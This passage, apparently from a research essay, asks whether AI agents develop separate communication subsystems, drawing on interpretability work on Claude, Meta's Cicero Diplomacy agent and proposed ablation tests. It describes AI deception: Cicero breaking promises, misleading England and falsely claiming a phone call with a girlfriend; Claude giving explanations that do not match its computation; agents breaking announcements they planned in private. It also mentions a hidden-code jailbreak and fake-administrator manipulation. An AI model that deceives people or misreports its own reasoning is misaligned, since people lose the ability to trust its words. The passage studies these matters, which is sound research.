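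where $m$ is the performance of the whole model, $m_C$ is that of the circuit, and $m_\emptyset$ is that of a model that receives only the wrong input. Suppose a model gives plural verbs 90 points more probability than singular ones after "The keys on the cabinet", and 90 points less after "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit alone gives them 63 points more, it recovers $(63+90)/(90+90) = 85\%$ of the performance. Hanna and colleagues used 85% as their threshold.

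Researchers found circuits for five language tasks and five tasks that require reasoning or knowledge, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then compared how many connections two circuits share and how well one circuit performs the other's task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance on the other task, $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both language | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both reasoning or knowledge | 0.11 | 0.14 |
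| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap between circuits is almost no evidence of a common language system. The performance results do distinguish language tasks from the others, and the distinction became clearer when Hanna and colleagues analysed individual neurons. But a circuit for one language task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another, much less than a single language module should recover.

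The results are easier to reconcile if each domain has a specialised core surrounded by neurons that many tasks share. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance has to include many components with small effects, whereas Han and colleagues counted only the most important neurons. When they widened their selection from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 5.4 to 1.4. In one model, ablating the top 5% lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. So whether language is separate in these models depends a good deal on how many neurons one counts as part of it.

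### Separation across shared neurons

Functions can be separate even if they share many neurons. In their October 2026 paper, Saha and colleagues studied language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, as well as the small networks described earlier. They tried to split each model's activity into one part for grammar and one for meaning. A good grammar part should represent sentences with the same structure similarly even when their words differ, and a good meaning part should represent paraphrases similarly.

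The researchers separated meaning from grammar poorly when they could only sort neurons into two groups. In one model, the meaning group was two-thirds as good as the grammar group at finding a sentence with the same grammar. That fell to 6% when each part could be a weighted mixture of all the neurons. The grammar part also fell from 84% to 34% as good as the meaning part at finding a paraphrase.

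Hanna and colleagues' overlap figures may therefore understate how separable language is. But this split is between grammar and meaning, and Han and colleagues count the meanings of words as part of language. Saha and colleagues also tested the language models by looking up similar sentences. In the smaller networks they had ablated each part and measured task performance, but they did not ablate either part of the language models to check whether the model still wrote grammatically or still made sense.

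### From grammar to communication

Grammar neurons do much less than a communication subsystem would. The eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement between words, the use of "any" and "some", the plurals of made-up nouns and the names of categories. None requires a model to decide what to tell someone. The social tasks are slightly closer to communication because a model has to infer how Ali feels after losing a competition, but it doesn't have to work out what Ali would find useful to hear.

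A minimal pair could test how a model chooses what to say by varying what the listener knows. In one version, Wei is about to drive across a bridge without knowing that it is closed. In the other, Wei closed it that morning. A helpful model should mention the closure only in the first version. If the neurons behind this choice were also important for planning a route, that would be evidence against a separate subsystem for deciding what to say.

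The reasoning tasks don't test goal-directed control either, since a model answering a question about buoyancy isn't choosing an action to achieve a goal. Language models also have no separate output for actions. A model working as an agent produces both a message to its user and a command to delete a file as text, so damage to its grammar might well affect both.

A model trained only to predict human text gets no feedback on how readers respond. Its output imitates signals but does not meet the earlier definition of a signal, because learning has not shaped it for its effect on a receiver. Han and colleagues studied models that were further trained to follow instructions. This training often rewards answers that people prefer, so it does shape the output for its effect on them.

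Hanna and colleagues studied models without this further training. They expect similar results for instruction-following models, since earlier work suggests that later training mostly strengthens existing circuits. If they are right, any separation arises before a model has any reason to influence a listener, so the need to coordinate can't have produced it.

Reuse may be a better explanation. A model can use the same rules of grammar whether a text is about physics or a quarrel, much as Kashtan and Alon's circuits could use the same comparisons when the goal changed. Such reuse could favour separate machinery for grammar even in a model that never communicates.

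Han and colleagues compare the similarity between brains and language models to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so the similarity is weaker evidence for a general principle of intelligence than it would be if the two had developed independently.

### Planning a line and finishing a sentence

Work on Anthropic's Claude models shows more clearly how a model arrives at its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace its neurons. Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how features influence one another in the copy, then tested their conclusions by changing the original model's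 activity.

In one test, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the new line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had selected an ending before writing the words that led to it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

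Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These features triggered a shared concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

In both cases, the network appears to produce the content first and then encode it. Neither case shows that different parts of the network do these two jobs, because the researchers changed the content but did not damage the encoding to see whether the plan survived.

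A language model sometimes seems to keep producing text after it has recognised a reason to stop. In a test of Claude's safeguards, a hidden code led the model to start giving bomb-making instructions. Its internal activity showed that it had recognised the request as dangerous well before it refused. Features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence first, and it refused at the start of the next one. This is a small amount of control independence, lasting about one sentence.

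### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

Language models also describe their own reasoning. If the process that does the reasoning also produces the description, damaging that process should change the description. If a different process produces it, the model could describe a method it never used.

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps:

1. One path estimates the approximate size of the sum.
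2. Another path, working at the same time, determines the last digit. Since 6 + 9 = 15, it is 5.
3. The model combines the two. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the only possibility that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate only has to narrow the sum down to ten consecutive numbers, because exactly one of them will have the right last digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples. That training does not reward the model for giving explanations that match its internal method.

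This resembles the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel, but Claude has no severed connection between the calculation and the explanation. A language model can draw on its earlier internal activity as it writes, so information about the calculation may have been available when Claude wrote the explanation, without influencing it.

The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the explanation is independent of the calculation, because the model might use some information about what it did and then describe it in familiar terms. To test this, researchers could disable the path that estimates the sum and ask again. If Claude still described carrying the 1 while giving a wrong answer, the explanation would not depend on that path.

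Accounts that a model writes before answering can be more accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activity included the step it described, taking the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that did not appear in its activity. When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer, much like Kurzban's press secretary.

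We can't tell from these examples how often models' accounts match their computations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. A missing trace is also weak evidence that a computation is absent when the method captures only part of what the model does.

Claude's statements about whether it knows something are more clearly linked to its internal activity. By default, a circuit makes it reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan's, "known answer" features switch that circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated those features and asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not know, it consistently answered that he plays chess. Whether the model answers therefore depends on an internal state, but that state can reflect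 familiarity with a name when the model knows nothing else about the person.

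## A Diplomacy player built with separate planning and dialogue parts

Claude plans and writes with the same network, so researchers have to look for any boundary between planning and writing. Meta built such a boundary into Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, by having one part choose moves and another write messages in English. Cicero therefore can't tell us whether a communication subsystem would develop by itself, but it shows what an agent can gain and lose by having one.

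In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Two equally strong units that try to enter the same region block each other, so a player usually needs another player's unit to support an attack, but agreements are not binding.

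### From a plan to a message and back

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They trained its dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, on nearly 13 million messages from human games. With each message, the model received the orders that the message seemed to be about, for both the sender and the recipient, which they called "intents". When Cicero plays, a planner supplies the intents.

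In one example, Cicero is Austria and has asked Italy for support into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero then goes through these steps:

1. A network takes in the board and the conversation and predicts what human players would do next.
2. The planner shifts these predictions towards orders that would benefit each player. It then picks Cicero's own orders as the best response.
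3. The planner picks orders for Italy too. From those that Italy seems reasonably likely to give, it takes the ones that are best for Austria. The intents include an Austrian move from Vienna to Bohemia, with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia.
4. The dialogue model writes candidate messages to fit the intents.
5. Filters reject candidates that look like nonsense, contradict the intents or would probably lead Italy to do something that hurts Austria.
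6. Cicero sends a message that passes. Here it agrees, and reports that its unit in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays its latest plan.

The reply can change that plan substantially. In another example, Cicero is France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, the planner predicts an 85% chance that it will, and Cicero pulls back too. If England refuses, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back its fleet but leaves its armies where they are.

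### How much a promise counts

To predict another player's orders, the planner combines what people usually do after such a conversation with what would benefit that player. In simplified form, the probability of orders $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would give those orders after the conversation, and $Q(a)$ is the score the player could expect from them, with 1 as the maximum for a game. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the conversation.

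Suppose England has promised to retreat, and people who make such promises keep them 80% of the time. If attacking would gain England 0.05, the predicted chance of an attack is 29% when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 97% when it is 0.01. Cicero uses a range of $\lambda$ values to allow for players who mostly keep their promises and players who mostly follow their interests.

Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising

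$$u(a) + 0.003\,\ln \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected score. If the conversation makes the promised orders ten times as likely as some alternative, the promise is worth $0.003 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.007$. An average player scores about 0.143, so Cicero will break its word for a fairly small gain. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not model how its messages will affect relationships later in the game.

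Cicero's messages about the current turn have little control independence because they follow the planner's latest plan. Its promises only weakly constrain the planner.

### What the division buys and costs

Separating planning from dialogue let Bakhtin and colleagues improve Cicero's play without changing its English. The planner learned to estimate the value of positions by playing against itself without conversations, which would have taken a lot of computation to simulate. Earlier agents that practised language against each other had drifted into codes that people could not understand. Training the dialogue model on human messages avoided this, much as the argument from convention would suggest.

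Checking the value of moves separately also makes Cicero harder to manipulate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a network that only imitates human moves. Playing England, it gave a 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the network switched to Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Cicero's planner corrects the error by checking whether the move is good.

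The intents also improved the messages. Experts on the team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version had written them. Adding intents to a model that already received the game state raised the share of messages consistent with the plan from 83% to 93%, and the share of notably high quality from 29% to 37%.

However, the intents contain only orders, so the planner cannot use them to make the dialogue part ask a question, give an explanation or take a friendlier tone. This is an example of the loss at a narrow interface described earlier. The part that decides whether to send a message doesn't receive the intents at all, so Cicero could stay silent when its plan required coordination. Bakhtin and colleagues added rules to make it send messages more often.

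The dialogue model also needed a lot of supervision. Filters for nonsense rejected 53% of its messages in league games, and some errors still got through. In an example from Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the model asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

The dialogue model comes close to being a communication subsystem by the definition used here. Cicero can play without it, and it can still write messages without the planner's intents. But it only produces messages, while a different network interprets incoming ones for the planner. Interpreting messages is therefore much more closely tied to choosing moves than writing them is.

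### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its opponents did not know that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

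To see how much talking helped, the team compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. With its final orders, Cicero gave or received 2.6 support moves per game that matched what the other player actually did, compared with 2.1 for the initial orders. The figure for human players was 3.5. Talking helped Cicero coordinate, but less than one might expect from its score.

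### True when sent and false later

Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England it will leave the English Channel, and plans to do so. Germany then offers to support an attack on England. The planner rates the attack as more valuable, so Cicero attacks. The message matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but the plan had changed by the time it submitted its orders. The change doesn't trigger a correction, because the part that decides when to send messages has no access to the plan.

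Cicero's developers did not regard this as lying. On Reddit in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that Cicero is designed to "never intentionally backstab".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). They defined deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that does not require an intention to lie. They also argued that a change of mind could not explain Cicero's behavior in one game. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

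*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (April 2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads other players to accept, even though its designers aimed for honesty.

Part of this dispute is about the word "deception". A program that drops promises for small gains can repeatedly mislead people even if every promise matches its plan at the time. Whether Cicero's messages always did match its plan is a factual question, and several details of the design suggest that they did not:

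- The planner chose intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year might not reflect any plan of Cicero's.
- In fast games, a separate machine handled each conversation. New messages from other players did not interrupt it, so it could send a message based on a plan that was already slightly out of date.
- The filter for messages that contradicted the intents caught only 65% of them in a test, which contained just 20 such messages.

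Any of these might help explain the North Sea case. Park and colleagues drew their evidence from the messages, not from a record of the planner's choices when Cicero sent them. Such a record would show whether Cicero already planned to attack when it reassured England.

Cicero could also mislead by omitting information. When the choice of message mattered enough, Cicero estimated how each of eight candidate messages would affect the recipient's orders and rejected the worst three. A truthful warning of an attack would tend to score badly.

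Cicero's most obvious falsehood had little to do with strategy. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But the planner could not have requested the excuse, because the intents contained only orders. The dialogue model probably produced it because people write such things, which makes it one of the few messages with real control independence.

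### How much of the success came from talk

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three of them could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent Cicero's normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games.

The type of message made no significant difference. Sending only messages about moves instead of random ones gained 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

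These games show that Cicero gains little from the content of its messages when it talks to copies of itself. The gain could be different with people, who may respond to friendliness or good arguments in ways that Cicero's planner does not.

Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games with two to four human players each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Before each negotiation, the humans entered the orders they planned to give. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if a player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

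| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero was thus about half as persuasive as people, yet it nearly always won, which is good evidence that its tactics were stronger than its talk. This doesn't show that talk was useless, because Wongkamjan and colleagues report no games in which a silent Cicero played against people.

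Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of humans' messages to one another. Yet the humans suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of those from other people. They knew that a program was playing and became fairly good at identifying it, which may have made them more suspicious.

The figures for broken commitments are rough. Only about half of the cases that the automatic detector flagged were real, and it could not detect a false promise of alliance that did not mention a move. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That seems too strong for its promises about moves, since the detector rarely found a broken one, but it may be more accurate for the rest of its conversation.

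### One model for planning and speaking

More recent players often use a single language model for both planning and dialogue. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and let them play without special training. The same model negotiates, keeps a private diary, rates its relationships with other players and writes its orders. Each model they benchmarked played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better. The game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, a problem Cicero's planner avoids by choosing from legal moves.

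Negotiation may sometimes reduce a good planner's advantage. OpenAI's o3 outscored another model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it. Only the first gap was statistically significant, and Duffy and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two gaps differed from each other. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies.

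A single model can also be easier to manipulate. In one experiment, Turkey had to win over players that all regarded it as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A command from a fake administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods but shifted the other players' ratings of Turkey more than twice as far. Messages can't command Cicero's planner this way, because they can influence its moves only by changing its predictions. Still, the players that Turkey persuaded all ran on one small model, and the experiment measured these ratings, not the players' orders.

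Using one model for both planning and dialogue doesn't guarantee that its messages match its plans. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied language-model agents that wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement in games other than Diplomacy. Agents that broke their announcements had usually already written in their private plans that they would. In the games with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases, so a later change of mind could not explain most of them. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

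### No comparison isolates the separation

Comparing Cicero with these newer players can't show what separating planning from dialogue contributes, because they also differ in size, training and planning method. *DipLLM* (2025) reports a fine-tuned language model that beat Cicero with 1.5% as much training data, but in a version of the game without messages. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tests language models with and without negotiation, but doesn't vary how they are built.

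Cicero's designers came closest to testing this when they removed parts of the system in simulated games. In each game, one altered copy played against either six agents that imitated humans or six complete copies of Cicero. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%.

| Version of Cicero | Score against imitation agents | Score against complete Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
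| No intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Planner's value estimates come only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Cutting the link from planner to speaker did not lower Cicero's score. But this version also lost its filters, so it sent more messages, and the imitation agents cooperated more with anyone who wrote to them often. Making Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score against them to 50.4%. The supplementary materials therefore warn that games against these agents are a poor test of message content.

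This experiment tests whether Cicero's planner should guide its dialogue model. Even a perfect version would not test whether the two should be separate networks, because removing the intents leaves both in place and makes them less connected.

Lowe and colleagues compared shared and separate message networks directly, but their agents had little reason to communicate. An equivalent test in Diplomacy would involve training two players on the same human games, with the same total number of parameters and the same planning algorithm. One player would use a single network to write messages and propose moves, and the other would use a separate network for each task. Both would have to play against people, since neither the imitation agents nor the copies of Cicero responded to messages as people do.

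## How to test an agent for a communication subsystem

Comparing two Diplomacy players, one with shared and one with separate networks, would show how much a built-in division between communication and the rest of the agent improves play. A different kind of test is needed to find out whether an agent has developed such a division on its own. That test has to distinguish how the agent's parts are connected, what each part does, and whether the agent's goals control its communication.

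One such test takes six steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical larger forager that has 400 hidden units. It can see which of five sites holds food, and it has to steer around obstacles to get there. On some trials it forages alone, and on others it can also send one of five symbols to a partner that can't see the food.

### Step 1: change the messages

The first test is to replace the sender's message with one it sent on another trial and see whether the receiver goes somewhere else. Like the causal influence of communication, this detects whether the receiver responds to messages. It comes first because there is no point in looking for the source of messages that have no effect.

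A real message from another trial is a better replacement than noise, which might confuse the receiver just by being unfamiliar. Zhang and Emu also checked their procedure in two ways. The measured effect had to be zero when they put the original message back in place of the substitute, and swapping messages had to make no difference when they stopped the receiver from reading them.

To conclude that messages do nothing, a researcher should decide beforehand how small an effect would be too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. Zhang and Emu set the limit at one percentage point in either direction. None of their results on the two sets of maths problems met this standard, so the messages could have been useful even where the estimated effect was smallest.

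### Step 2: find the candidate units

Comparing trials that call for different symbols but the same movement, such as waiting in the nest when the food is at site 2 or at site 3, can identify units that matter for messages. Removing the partner and moving the food or an obstacle can identify units that matter for solo action. Attribution patching can then rank the units by their estimated effect. A unit may predict the message without influencing it, as with Lowe and colleagues' leaked messages.

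Some units, such as any that store the food's location, will probably rank high on both lists. They should stay in both sets, because leaving them out would make the two abilities look more separate than they are. The researcher should also choose the sets using one group of trials and test them on another, because some units will rank high by chance.

The search should also cover weighted mixtures of units. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, the best sorting of whole units into two groups that a search found scored only 0.08 for double dissociation, while rotating the activity before splitting it raised the score to 0.37. Less constrained mixtures scored higher still, but they also make it easier to find a split by chance, which is another reason to test on new trials. A mixture that only correlates with the partner's activity, like the shared subspaces in mice, is a poor candidate because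 it might not affect any message.

### Step 3: silence each set and measure both abilities

The test is to silence the message units and measure both signalling and solo foraging, then restore those units and do the same with the action units. The partner should stay unchanged throughout, since a partner that kept learning could adapt to the damaged messages and hide the drop in signalling.

Silencing almost any units does some harm, so the loss from silencing a candidate subsystem needs to be compared with the loss from silencing random units. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, then combined the results from many groups. With only one candidate, 19 comparisons are too few, because an ordinary group would cause a larger loss than all of them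 one time in 20. Several hundred random sets would be better, and they should be about as active as the candidate.

### Step 4: change the goal and keep the facts

Testing control independence requires changing the sender's goal, which the tests so far have not done. An experimenter can do this by adapting outcome devaluation. With the message channel closed, a sender with two partners learns that one of them now reduces its reward by coming to the food, while the other is still welcome. The experimenter then reopens the channel, switches off learning and compares the sender's messages with the ones it used to send about the same sites.

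Learning has to be off because feedback could let a sender slowly change its messages by trial and error, even if the part that produces them had no access to the new goal. A second sender should get the same amount of silent training with the old goal, to check whether extra training alone disturbs the messages.

The food sites must stay the same too. Wu and Xiao changed the private state, which altered both the facts and the rewards, so the new messages could reflect either. The sender's movements show whether its goal changed, because it should stop leading its partner to the food if doing so reduces its reward.

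Comparing the sender's messages to the welcome partner and the costly partner helps to distinguish a lie from a new code. Suppose the sender used to send symbol 3 for site 3 and now sends it to the costly partner when the food is at site 1. If the sender still sends symbol 1 to the welcome partner when the food is there, the code is intact and the sender is misleading the costly partner.

### Step 5: change the partner and the task

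A researcher can repeat the ablations in a new arena, and with new partners that have learned the same code. Ablating units that handle messages should still have an effect, while ablating units tied to one route or one partner's habits should not. A harder test is to freeze the message units, retrain the rest of the network on a new task and check whether the old partners still understand the agent. Freezing random units instead provides a control.

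If the units don't carry over, the network may have built a second set for the same job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned addition twice, once for each pair. When they removed the weights that one type of network (an LSTM) needed for the first sum, it got 2% of the first sums right and 100% of the second. A researcher who finds no sign of the old message units working in a new arena should therefore return to step 2 to look for new ones.

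### Step 6: retrain, and remove the message head

The researcher should repeat everything on perhaps 20 separately trained networks, because identical conditions can produce different ways of signalling, as they did for Wischmann and colleagues' robots.

Some of those networks should have no message head, because giving messages their own output could cause the separation that the test is meant to detect. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that either added or multiplied the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Comparing the two experiments, they concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the operations are.

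The agent could instead use the same outputs for moves and symbols, with a cue indicating which is due. Or agents could signal by moving, as Quinn's robots did. Step 1 would then be to replace what the partner senses with a recording of the sender from another trial.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The intact forager gets its partner to the right site on 95% of trials and reaches the food alone on 95%. The message set and the action set each contain 20 units, with none in common. Silencing them causes these losses, in percentage points:

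| Units silenced | Signalling | Solo foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Message units | 46 | 6 |
| Action units | 14 | 38 |

Saha and colleagues' index takes the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracts the larger of the two side effects, with a minimum of zero:

$$\max\left(\min(46, 38) - \max(6, 14),\ 0\right) = 24$$

That is 0.24 on their scale, where 1 is a perfect double dissociation. The best of 1,000 pairs of random sets scores 0.03.

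On most of the failed trials that make up the 14-point side effect, the sender names the wrong site and then walks to it. It uses the code correctly but reports a mistaken belief, so the action units seem to supply some of the content that the message units encode.

Before the change of goal, 95% of messages named the right site. Afterwards, 94% of messages to the welcome partner still did, but only 8% of messages to the unwelcome partner did. Random symbols would name the right site 20% of the time, so the sender avoids naming it to the unwelcome partner.

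The verdict differs for the three senses of separation:

- There is little structural modularity. Nearly all possible connections exist within each set, but so do 60% of those between the sets. The formula for two equal groups gives $Q = 0.4/3.2 = 0.125$, a quarter of its maximum.
- There is functional specialisation, mainly for encoding. The message units do little for foraging, but signalling still needs the action units.
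- The code has control independence and the choice of what to say does not, because the sender uses the same symbols as before but now chooses them to suit its new goal.

In a new arena, silencing the message units has much the same effect. Of 20 networks with a message head, 17 score higher than 95% of their random pairs, compared with four of 20 without the head. About one in 20 would do so by chance, so a few networks may have developed a separate encoder without the head, but in most cases the designer's message head was responsible.

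### When modular wiring hides mixed jobs

The example has one kind of separation without the other, and the reverse can also happen. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) had already run a version of their two-digit experiment with 100 neurons in each half of the network. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even, so the halves needed to exchange only whether their digits were odd.

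The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

- They froze the network and retrained only the output of one half, first to name its own digit and then to name the other half's. A specialised half should do much better on its own.
- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each half.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other and checked how similar a half's activity stayed. A specialised half should respond mainly to changes in its own digit.

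In the first measure, a retrained output that could read all 100 neurons did very well even if the connections among those neurons were random and untrained. It relied on information that came in with the image, which the half might never have used. Béna and Goodman therefore made all the information pass through five neurons before it reached the output. A researcher who trains a classifier to read the food site from a forager's units faces the same problem, because the classifier could succeed even if the forager doesn't use that information to write messages.

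If $M_{\text{own}}$ and $M_{\text{other}}$ are a half's results for the two digits, its specialisation is

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

A half that named its own digit 90% of the time and the other 80% of the time would score only 0.06.

Over ten repeats, the retraining and activity measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves existed. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but only slightly until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, with about 18% of the connections in place, a network could have almost no specialisation by any of the three measures.

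Béna and Goodman's later experiments with smaller halves helped to explain this. Specialisation fell when the two digits tended to match, since one half's digit then revealed the other's. It also fell when both halves saw both images, and they then specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. A forager's message and action parts would usually draw on the same view of the world, so they resemble the halves that saw both images.

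Specialisation also changed within a single trial. When the halves had many connections between them, they lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to exchange information. An ablation that lasts the whole trial could miss this change, so it would help to silence the forager's message units separately before, during and after it chooses a symbol.

Communication that needs more than one bit might change how much wiring a network can have before its jobs mix.

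### Clustering the weights or learning a mask

Researchers can search a network's wiring for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups might do. They use the size of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link, then look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks usually divide into such groups more cleanly than untrained networks, and often more cleanly than the same trained networks with their weights shuffled within each layer. The sizes of the weights alone therefore don't explain the groups.

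Hod and colleagues silenced groups found by clustering in networks that classify images. More of these groups were important than would be expected of random groups, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. Clustering can therefore suggest parts worth testing, but it leaves most of the work of finding out what they do.

A learned mask instead starts with an ability and finds the weights that support it. Csordás and colleagues froze a trained network and gave each weight a switch that kept or removed it. They then trained the switches to preserve one ability while removing as many weights as possible. The remaining weights form the mask for that ability. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest. They used this inversion to show that the network computed the two sums with different weights.

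They argue that grouping whole neurons can miss a separation of this kind. Two abilities might use different weights but pass through the same neuron, which would do little more than relay signals.

For the forager, one could learn one mask for sending messages and another for solo foraging. Suppose the message mask has 100 weights and the foraging mask has 380, including all 100 from the message mask. The shared weights are only 26% of the weights that appear in at least one mask, but they are 100% of the smaller mask. The second figure is more informative because it shows that every weight used for messages is also used for foraging. The masks are also comparable only if the two abilities are about equally hard. In Csordás and colleagues' networks, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and this difference alone limits how similar the two masks can look.

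One weakness of masks is that a search through enough weights can find a capable network inside a random, untrained one. Béna and Goodman checked that their masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones, and a test of an agent should include the same check. The size of a mask also depends on how heavily the researcher penalises each weight it keeps.

Clustering is therefore better for measuring structural modularity, while masks are better for measuring functional specialisation. Neither method can test control independence, because both leave the agent's goal unchanged.

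### Double dissociation without modules

Step 3 relies on double dissociation, which can also be misleading. Some people with brain damage read abstract words better than concrete ones (one patient read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones), and others show the reverse (another patient read 13% and 67%). This looks like evidence for two separate parts, one for each kind of word.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same pattern in an artificial network that had no such parts. The network learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how it worked:

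1. Letter units activated ten hidden units, which activated 98 units for features of meaning.
2. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units and helped to turn a rough meaning into the exact one.
3. Another ten hidden units passed the meaning on to the units for sounds.

Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units helped them more. Every word used both the clean-up units and the direct route from the letters to the hidden units, but abstract words depended more on the direct route. As a result, cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words, while cutting connections in the direct route mainly harmed abstract words.

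Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", and that the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This seems right, and it means the double dissociation did reveal a division of labour. But it would be a mistake to name one place after concrete words and the other after abstract words.

A researcher could make the same mistake with the forager. Suppose it has to remember the food site to report it in the nest, but can steer by what it sees. Damage to its memory would then ruin its messages, and damage to its vision would ruin its steering. To check whether the "message units" are really memory units, the researcher could also test the agent on a solo task that needs memory and on a message about something in plain view. If damaging those units harms the solo task but not the message, they are for memory.

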